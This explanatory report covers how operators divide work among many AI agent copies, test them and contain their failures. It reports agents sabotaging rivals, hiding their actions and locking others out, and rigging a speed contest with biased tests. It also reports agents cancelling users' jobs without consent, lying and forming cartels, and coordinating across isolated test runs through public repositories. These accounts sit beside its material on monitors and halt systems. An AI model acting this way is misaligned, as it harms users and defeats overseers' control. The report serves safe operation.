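Splitting up the work went well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each copy could take a different one. Later, each copy worked on getting a different small program, such as the database SQLite, to compile. The copies then moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Compiling it was one very large job, so every copy hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, and running sixteen copies was no more useful than running one.

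The claim files couldn't help, because there was only one visible task to claim. Carlini's solution was to give each copy a different view of the problem:

1. An established compiler, GCC, compiled a randomly chosen majority of the kernel's files, and the new compiler handled the rest.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had no bug in its share of the files.
3. If the kernel failed, the copy handed some of its files back to GCC and tried again, which narrowed down the location of the bug.

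The copies could now fix different bugs in different files at the same time. Suppose 20 files in the kernel trigger bugs, and each test uses the new compiler on a random twentieth of all files. Each copy then encounters one of these bugs on average, and two copies that each encounter exactly one will encounter the same one only 5% of the time. Ordinary software makes the random selection that breaks the symmetry between the copies, so the method doesn't depend on the model's ability to randomize.

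The method misses faults that appear only when the new compiler handles two particular files together, so Carlini had to search for such pairs separately. It also requires a trusted program that can do the rest of the job, which most projects lack. Without one, an operator can sometimes test one part of a system against simple stand-ins for the other parts.

Even with separate tasks, copies often reimplemented existing functions. Carlini therefore assigned one copy to find duplicates and combine them.

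The compiler group merged its work far more successfully than the 80 copies of the same model that built a game, although merge conflicts were frequent in both projects. Each compiler copy had to bring in the others' changes, resolve any conflicts and upload the result before releasing its claim. In the game swarm, a pull request could apparently stay open with nobody responsible for finishing it. The compiler group was also smaller and had much better tests, so the merging rule probably explains only part of its advantage.

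### From a flat group to planners

Claiming tasks stops two copies from doing the same one, but it doesn't make any copy take a difficult one. After Cursor replaced the locks in its flat group, the agents still preferred small, safe changes, which Lin attributes to the lack of a hierarchy. No agent took responsibility for hard problems or for building a feature from start to finish, and the group stayed busy for long periods without making progress.

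Copies working on shared code may also have reason to be cautious and choose short tasks, because other copies' changes can invalidate unfinished work. If this happens to a piece of work once every 30 minutes on average, a five-minute task has about an 85% chance of being finished before it happens, while a one-hour task has about a 14% chance.

Cursor's next design gave the agents different jobs:

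- Planners continually explore the code and write tasks. They can start sub-planners for particular areas, so planning also happens in parallel.
- Workers each take one task, finish it and upload the changes. They don't coordinate with other workers or think about the project as a whole.
- A judge decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The next cycle then starts fresh, so that agents don't carry old misunderstandings forward.

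Lin reports that this solved most of the coordination problems. In one trial, agents spent close to a week writing a web browser from scratch and produced more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Hundreds of workers uploaded changes to the same branch with few conflicts. In another trial, agents took more than three weeks to move Cursor's own code from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. That change had passed early automatic checks but still needed careful review.

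Line counts measure how much the agents wrote, not how good it was, and Cursor didn't run the two designs side by side on the same project. The new design also had some of the expected delays. Planners did not start again as soon as their tasks were complete, and some agents ran for far too long.

The game swarms gained little from assigned roles, perhaps because the roles existed only in the prompt. Cursor also changed how agents received work, giving each worker a defined task that left it nothing to negotiate with its peers. This explanation is uncertain because the two companies also used different models and projects.

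### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

Part of a planner's advantage may come from seeing all the demands at once. Paliskara and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with users who wanted different things from a shared resource. They compared a coordinator, one agent serving every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The 77 scenarios covered a shared token budget, a queue for merging code before a release, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings.

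In the budget scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers had more jobs than they had enough tokens to complete. The table shows the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible total.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, able to exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, no messages | 7% | 2% |

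Larger teams left more of the work undone. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents took any action, an average of 2.6 agents per team. In teams of sixteen, only 10% did, an average of 1.6 per team. The scenarios differed between team sizes, which may account for some of the drop.

Agents running GPT and Qwen models had the opposite fault. They stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode on average. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario, so an operator who looks only at total output could mistake the interference for good coordination.

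The teams mainly lacked an agreed order of priority. In the merge queue, four agents could not merge every change before the deadline. The teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinators. Of any two changes that a team merged, the more valuable one went first only 19–49% of the time, no better than a random order. With the coordinators, it went first 97–100% of the time.

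Appointing a leader helped in the budget scenarios. Teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator when they had an extra agent with no jobs of its own and instructions to rank jobs by value, though the largest teams did not. In the merge queue, teams didn't need a leader. Opus 5's teams did about as well without a leader as with one once the researchers told all the agents the release manager's priority order. Sonnet 5's teams also needed an instruction to drop the last change.

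In the group orders, the problem was timing. One user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had almost always received a message about the request, but the message was in its context when it ordered in only 47–67% of cases. When the researchers reran failed episodes with a program that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages, 73% of Opus 5's episodes and 62% of Sonnet 5's succeeded. When they reran the episodes unchanged, 46% and 30% succeeded, and letting only a leader place the order did no better than rerunning them unchanged.

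Communication can also lower a team's success rate. In the clinic, where agents could all read shared patient notes, Opus 5's teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them. Better instructions had a larger effect. After the researchers told every agent to insist on same-day appointments, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, the success rate of Opus 5's teams with messages rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. This was higher than the 84.3% the coordinator had reached without these instructions, so a coordinator doesn't always have the advantage.

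A single agent could easily handle every request in the study, so the coordinator lost little by doing all the work itself. It would lose more on a project that would take one agent months. For such a project, the results support having one agent or program set priorities while many others do the work.

### Copies with incompatible instructions

An operator can also assign the same part of a project to several copies with different goals. Anthropic tested this after noticing similar behavior in real use. It told three copies of one model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. At first, none knew about the others. Each could have done the job alone, so the failures that followed came from running them together. Hammond and colleagues call this kind of failure conflict.

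Copies of every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid one another's work, interfered with one another's programs and access, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into three kinds:

- Force: one copy locks the others out.
- Withdrawal: all but one copy give up.
- Truce: all the copies agree to stop or to settle the matter some other way.

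Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or ran out of time, with dozens left unresolved. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In other runs, some copies withdrew rather than escalate further.

A truce usually began when the copies realized that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They then removed their harmful code, explained the conflict in shared files and asked a person to decide. Even when Mythos copies reached an agreement, they had often locked the others out first. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can use force sooner.

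Users may not get what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the copies held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The copy working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favor its own version. The losing copies then handed over the code and abandoned their users' instructions.

The simplest prevention is to record an owner for each part of the project and have the scaffolding refuse to assign that part again with a different goal. The operator should also limit what each copy can change. In this experiment, copies had administrator rights on the machine they were fighting over, so one could lock out the rest. A copy that finds its work repeatedly undone should stop and report the problem to a person.

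### What made the largest projects divisible

Some of the largest fleets of 2026 translated known mathematical proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean took dozens of agents 11 days in August. Their early attempts failed and supplied only about 7% of the substantial lines in the final proof. According to Anthropic's account, the agents quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, adds that the agents duplicated work.

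The project recovered when the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform built around a shared graph of mathematical statements. Martin describes how it divides the work:

1. Any agent can split a statement into smaller ones, and the graph records which statements depend on which.
2. Other agents ask the graph for unproved statements that are ready to work on.
3. Each statement and its proof have their own file, which compiles independently, so agents don't have to edit the same files.

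Statements in Lean are exact, which makes the work unusually easy to divide. Once the wording of a smaller statement is fixed, one agent can prove it while another uses it in the larger proof, so agents can work on a long chain of dependent theorems at the same time. Lean also checks each piece automatically, so no reviewer has to read it before others build on it.

According to Anthropic's technical report, the agents proved about 30,300 theorems on the platform, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them. Fewer than 3% went unused, though this doesn't count failed proof attempts.

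The later run with 1,000 agents used a newer model and replaced Prove2Me with a general-purpose database. It used a third as many output tokens as the first project and produced a proof one-seventh as long. It finished in 28.7 hours instead of 11 days, about nine times as fast. But if each agent had written at the same rate as before, the run would have been about thirty times as fast, because it had at least ten times as many agents and a third as much text to write. The agents may have spent more time waiting for one another or for Lean's checks, or the newer model may write more slowly.

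These agents also had a head start. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, consisting of the final theorem and 59 milestones, along with 47 lemmas that the earlier project had already proved. The run therefore shows that a fleet can organize itself with general tools once it has good milestones, but not that it could have found those milestones without help.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even larger project, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The agents started from a blueprint with 108 milestones, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have published as a map in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. A Chinese news article, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), reports about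 380 smaller tasks. At an average of more than 110,000 lines each, even these must have needed to be divided further.

People had already divided much of the work. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles, and each article states results that others can use without repeating the argument. But the agents inherited the mistakes in this plan. Axiom lists 34 noteworthy places where the Lean proof had to depart from the published record. The most serious was a flaw in a published argument for one of the main theorems, and fixing it required a different route and a new result. Checking each step exposed the errors, but assigning more agents to the original tasks could not have corrected the plan.

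Searching for a new proof is harder to divide because nobody knows in advance which parts will be needed. In a project on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic used 60 subagents. Two developed the key ideas, 13 contributed ideas to them, 13 checked the arguments and two helped write the paper. The other 30 tried to develop new ideas and failed, but the operator could not have known which ones to leave out.

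Such searches can also require a lot of communication. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI reports that its agents took about 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says the agents sent 2.7 million messages and used about 130 billion output tokens. The second Fermat run used roughly 2 billion output tokens, but it was reproducing an existing proof.

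Operators of ordinary software projects can prepare the work in a similar way. They can define how each part connects to the others before assigning it, write tests for those connections, keep each part in its own files and record the dependencies in a database. Tests are weaker than Lean's checks, and a part that passes may still fail when combined with the others, so operators should combine the parts often. The database also shows how many copies the project can use. If 40 tasks are ready to start, a forty-first copy has to wait or duplicate another copy's work.

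## Testing a fleet before release and containing failures in operation

The copies first have to run together somewhere their failures can do no harm, however the operator divides the work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, recommends four stages: simple simulations, tests of the full system in a sealed environment, a small pilot on real work, and full deployment with monitoring. The guide warns that a closely supervised pilot can hide coordination problems, which then appear when fewer people are watching.

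The operator should run the tests below in the sealed environment. The copies need the same model, instructions, tools and permissions that they will have after release, because adding a tool or rewording a prompt in effect creates a different agent. The operator should also write down the limits before the first run, so that they aren't chosen to excuse a bad result.

### The test plan

| Test | Set-up | Result that stops the release |
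|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | A lone copy does its share of the work, many times | It fails more often than the operator can accept |
| 2, 10 and 100 copies | Same task and same share per copy at each size | Copies get stuck and don't recover unaided, or 100 copies finish less in total than 10 |
| Synchronized start | All 100 copies begin in the same second | Demand exceeds the limit of a shared service, or two copies take the same task |
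| Slow or failed service | A shared service slows down tenfold, then stops, then returns | Output doesn't return to normal by itself within the agreed time |
| Misleading input | One wrong figure in a document that every copy reads | The copies take more wrong actions than the operator can undo before anyone notices |
| Contradictory instructions | Two groups get incompatible goals for the same files | Copies undo one another's work or block one another's access instead of reporting the conflict |

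The operator should first run a single copy and record its success rate, its speed, and the requests and tokens it uses per finished task. Comparing the runs at each fleet size with this baseline shows how much each added copy contributes, as in the warehouse table. If 10 copies finish 57 tasks an hour and 100 copies finish only 50, the operator would do better to release 10.

Two copies are enough to reveal a deadlock over two files, but filling a disk or reaching a rate limit may take a hundred. If ten copies pass and a hundred fail, testers can try sizes in between to find where the failures begin. An operator who expects the fleet to grow should also test it above its planned size.

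Launching copies at different times normally keeps them from starting together, but a power cut or network failure can still bring them all back at once. Copies are also most alike at their first step, so a test that starts them all together is the best chance to catch them claiming the same task.

Testers should try service failures of several lengths, including some longer than the copies' timeouts. In the earlier example of 1,000 copies, the service recovered from a two-second freeze but not from a 30-second one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an Australian government report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), suggests injecting other faults, such as missing helper agents, corrupted intermediate results and tools that contradict each other. Testers then see whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers from it. They also need to check the finished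 work, because a copy that gets no answer and reports success anyway won't show up in the count of retries.

The 2025 guide gives an example of a misleading input in which an agent that forecasts demand for a factory misreads the figure "105K units", and the agents that handle purchasing, production and shipping all act on the error. Reid and colleagues propose planting this error in a simulation and measuring how much the resulting orders cost and how long a human manager takes to trace them to their source. An operator can use such measurements to limit how long an error may go unnoticed. If 100 copies each make six wrong changes an hour and no one notices for two hours, staff have 1,200 changes to undo. If they can undo only 200, someone has to notice within 20 minutes.

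The test should continue until a correction has reached every copy. The government report describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Using different models didn't prevent this. After planting an error, testers should publish the correction and count how many copies still act on the error an hour later.

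The test of contradictory instructions can repeat Anthropic's experiment in which three copies had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. A milder version changes an instruction halfway through a run. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with a $20,000 spending limit. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. In a fleet, copies that started before the change may keep working under the old limit while others use the new one. The operator should stop the release if any copy exceeds the new limit.

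### How many runs a rare failure needs

Suppose each run of the fleet fails with probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a fleet completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs. An operator who runs the fleet once a day and will accept one failure a year needs a rate below 1/365, which takes about 1,100 clean runs to show at the same confidence level.

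If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 475 runs instead of 300. If the operator then changes the fleet to fix the fault, the count restarts from zero. Repeating the test until it passes is not valid, because a fleet that fails in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure, but a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten such tests.

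Running 300 copies together once gives one observation of whether the fleet deadlocks, not 300. If that run is clean, the formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the probability of deadlock. Even for mistakes that each copy makes by itself, the effective sample size from 300 copies can be close to one.

The runs also have to be independent of one another. Between runs, the operator should reset shared files and databases, issue new identifiers and vary the tasks. The operator should also block access to the internet during runs. Anderson describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which copies of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. Runs connected in this way may all pass or all fail for the same reason.

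Three hundred runs of 100 copies are expensive and may still miss failures that need a rare trigger. Reid and colleagues therefore prefer deliberate disturbances to many repetitions under normal conditions. Suppose a shared service freezes in one run in a thousand. Then 300 ordinary runs have a 74% chance of including no freeze. If the operator instead causes a freeze in each of 30 runs and the fleet recovers every time, the fleet would fail in at most about 10% of freezes, or 0.01% of all runs. This bound covers only failures caused by freezes, and it depends on knowing how often freezes happen.

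A simulation may also produce fewer failures than the real environment would. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate seen in simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger the less the simulation resembles the real system. Multiplying an observed rate of zero still gives zero, so after runs with no failures it makes more sense to multiply the upper bound on the failure rate. If 300 clean simulated runs give an upper bound of 1%, a factor of five supports a claim that the real failure rate is at most 5%.

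### What model developers test

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing the model's abilities, its risks and the tests they ran. In August 2026, Anderson wrote that these cards contained almost no multi-agent evaluation. The exceptions were some basic capability tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

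Vending Bench Arena shows that testing agents together can be useful. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied to others in the Arena, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks. When it left both out of Opus 4.8's training, the behavior disappeared. But the Arena is a contest between rivals, so it is a poor test of whether a hundred copies working for one operator will deadlock or overload a database.

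Anderson's claim is one researcher's reading of the cards available in August. It is consistent with Anthropic publishing its experiments on game-building swarms and conflicting instructions in a separate research report. Newer cards may contain more, so an operator should check the card of the model it uses for specific tests and the number of copies and runs in each. If the card has none, the operator shouldn't assume that anyone has done such tests.

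Reid and colleagues say that testing a fleet before release is hard because the number of possible states grows very quickly with the number of agents, outcomes vary between runs, and the agents adapt to one another. Existing benchmarks therefore use simplified simulations. Many fleet failures also depend on the operator's own database, permissions and rate limits, which a system card can't cover.

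### What to monitor

The same measurements that decide the release can serve as alarms afterwards.

| Signal | What it usually shows | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies waiting for one another in a cycle | Deadlock | A queue that will clear, if the fleet has several interchangeable resources |
| Finished work per copy | Contention if it falls as copies are added, livelock if it nears zero while copies stay busy | Harder tasks |
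| Share of requests that are retries | An overloaded service, or an overload that sustains itself if the share stays high after the service recovers | One faulty copy that retries constantly |
| Unanimity on open choices | Herding, or a shared input that decides for every copy | One option that really is best |
| Bursts of identical errors | A shared cause, such as an update or a document | One copy repeating the same error |

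The clean test runs give the normal level for each signal. For finished work, the operator can also mix a few standard tasks into each day's load, because a slowdown on these can't be due to harder tasks. For unanimity, the agreement test gives the level to expect if copies chose independently. If unanimity jumps after someone edits a shared page, the edit is the likely cause.

Bursts of errors are the easiest signal to interpret. Suppose each of 1,000 copies runs into a certain error once in 1,000 hours on average, so the fleet sees about one an hour. If the errors were independent, five copies would hit it within the same minute less than once in 100,000 years, so chance would almost never trigger an alarm set at five copies a minute. The alarm won't detect a shared mistake that produces no error message, such as a misread date, so someone still has to check samples of the finished work.

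These signals require records that distinguish the copies. If all copies log in with the same account, nobody can tell whether fifty errors came from fifty copies or from one. Reid and colleagues recommend a lasting identifier for each running instance, linked to a named owner.

Someone also has to review the copies' logs together. Anderson cites a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers split their work into harmless-looking pieces among separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring missed the pattern. An accidental fleet failure can also go unnoticed when each copy's log is read separately.

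Human reviewers need monitoring too, because a growing fleet can outpace them without any visible failure. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long approvals wait, how much time reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the agents. If the load exceeds a set limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

They also recommend planting known errors among the real work. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of the 20 planted errors and also find 30 real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 50 real errors, and the reviewers missed about 20.

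### Staged updates and separate groups

All the copies share a model and standing instructions, so a bad update to either can affect the whole fleet. An operator with 1,000 copies can limit the damage by updating 10 copies first, then 100, then the rest. If the new version fails on 1% of tasks and the failures are independent, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure by the time the first 10 copies have each done 30 tasks.

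The first stage can't reveal a failure that depends on how many copies are running. If the new version always chooses the same server, ten copies will do no harm, but a thousand will overload it. The new version should therefore pass the 100-copy tests before any working copy receives it. The mixture of old and new versions also needs testing. For example, a fleet of robots halfway through an update from "keep right" to "keep left" will have standoffs.

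The operator also needs to keep the old version available and save the copies' work at intervals, so that the copies can return to a state from before the update.

Splitting a fleet into separate groups keeps a failure from spreading through shared resources. A fleet of 1,000 copies can be split into ten groups of 100, each with its own database, queue, machines and account with the model service. If one group fills its disk, the other 900 copies keep running. The number of pairs of copies that could conflict also falls from 499,500 to 49,500.

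Dividing the fleet into groups with their own test machines can leave one group waiting while another group's machines stand unused. It also doesn't protect against faults in anything the groups still share. Ten groups with the same model and style guide will all repeat a mistake in the guide. Updating one group at a time helps with this and lets the operator compare the updated group with the others on the same day's work.

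### A halt that works

Sometimes the operator has to stop every copy. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the best-documented system for this, which the company announced in November 2026. The system tracks every job that runs a model in OpenAI's research infrastructure, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works:

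1. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model at work. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. When the job next asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.
4. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system is back.

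The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that stores recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. The refusal by default covers all research on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. Public services such as ChatGPT have separate emergency procedures.

Control Room is one layer of a broader scheme. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. During research, models train without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

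Blocking the model's output is a good way to halt a fleet because it doesn't depend on the copies' cooperation. Even a copy that the operator has lost track of can't choose its next action without the model. But the halt takes 35 seconds, and if 1,000 copies each act every ten seconds, they take another 3,500 actions in that time. If detection takes five minutes, the same fleet takes 30,000 actions before the halt even begins, so an operator usually gains more from faster alarms than from a faster halt.

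Programs that copies have already started will keep running after the model calls stop, as the polling scripts in Anthropic's job-queue experiment would have. The halt therefore also has to end running processes and withdraw credentials. Reid and colleagues add that stopping an agent should stop every agent it has started. As a backup, they suggest limiting how long each agent can run and how many can exist at once.

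If agents refuse by default, a fault in the halt system stops the whole fleet. This is acceptable for research jobs but could be dangerous for vehicles, as when Cruise's cars lost contact with a server and stopped in traffic. A halt for robots or cars should send them to places where they can wait without blocking others, using onboard software that works without a connection.

An operator should run an unannounced test of the halt system on a full-size fleet and record when the last model output and the last outside action occurred, which processes kept running, and which locks were still held. The operator should also switch off the halt system in a second test.

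### Restarting in batches

Restarting all the copies at once repeats the synchronized start under worse conditions, because the model must reprocess each copy's whole context. Suppose 1,000 copies have contexts of 40,000 tokens each, and the model service handles 5 million tokens a minute, of which the fleet's normal work uses 3 million. A simultaneous restart queues 40 million tokens, which take eight minutes to process, and copies with shorter timeouts will give up and resend their requests. Restarting 50 copies a minute uses 2 million tokens a minute, which fits within the spare capacity, and brings the whole fleet back in 20 minutes.

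The first batch to restart should also be a test. One copy restarts first, then ten, and the rest follow only if the signals stay normal. OpenAI restarted training in a similar order in August 2026, after pausing some of it for two weeks following its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites, as a reason for the pause, early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones tested the model's behavior and the new safeguards.

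Before restarting any copy, the operator has to remove the cause of the failure from everything the copies will read. A copy that resumes from its saved context brings back any false figure in that context, so it should resume from a point before the error. Clearing shared files may not be enough. Anderson notes that before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had cleared the agents' first message board without recognizing what it was, and the agents, which still had the same impossible tasks and a place to write, eventually set up another.

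### Official guidance, and who answers for a failure

The two Australian documents cover different parts of an operator's job. The 2025 guide assumes that one organization controls every agent. It covers how to identify failures and estimate how likely they are, but not how to prevent them or which risks are acceptable. The 2026 report adds prevention and recovery, also covers agents that belong to different organizations, and identifies who can apply each control.

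Two Gradient Institute documents recommend starting small and testing the whole system. They share four authors and were written with support from the same government department, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Neither specifies how many runs to do or what failure rate should stop a release, so operators have to decide both themselves.

The guidance is also less specific about copies than about teams of different agents. To detect excessive similarity, the 2025 guide suggests checking whether agents share a model, training data and prompts. Copies already share all three, so only the guide's measurements of how much outputs differ are informative. Reid and colleagues caution that these measurements can overstate variety when agents express the same idea in different words. In 2026, the companies they consulted rarely made agents coordinate on purpose, except for coding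 agents that start helper agents, so the advice draws on little experience with large fleets.

Responsibility is fairly clear within a single organization, which controls all the agents. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable person or body to answer for each agent. If a vendor runs the agent, they consider that the vendor and its customer deploy it jointly, so the two still need a contract that divides the costs of a failure.

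When several organizations' agents work together under shared rules, even a simple order can cause a dispute. In an example from Reid and colleagues' report, a buyer's agent orders 18 units of coffee for 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on March 7, but the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on July 3, even though both agents filled in the form correctly. Reid and colleagues recommend that the organizations agree in advance on the meaning of such terms, liability, how to settle disputes, and joint tests.

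Finding out what happened requires records from both sides. If each company logs only its own agents and the identifiers don't match, nobody can reconstruct the sequence of events. The report proposes shared identities and a common log in which each organization signs its own entries. The signature prevents an organization from later denying that it made an entry, though it doesn't prove that the entry is true.

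Some failures have no single culprit, even when the records are perfect. Suppose 40 companies each run 25 copies of the same model, and all 1,000 copies retry against one public software library at the same moment. Each company has stayed within reasonable limits, and its logs show only 25 retries. Only the library's operator can see the overload and impose quotas. Reid and colleagues point out that such harm can be attributed only to the participants as a group. If the parties agree beforehand which roles are responsible, they don't have to find a decisive mistake afterwards.

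When agents meet on the open internet without shared rules, nobody can require them to identify their owners, and no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through services they all use. What legal protection an operator would have if it stopped everyone's agents to end such a failure is also unclear. Reid and colleagues leave these questions to lawyers and regulators. For now, they advise companies to treat unknown agents as untrustworthy and to set hard limits on how fast their own agents act and how much they consume.
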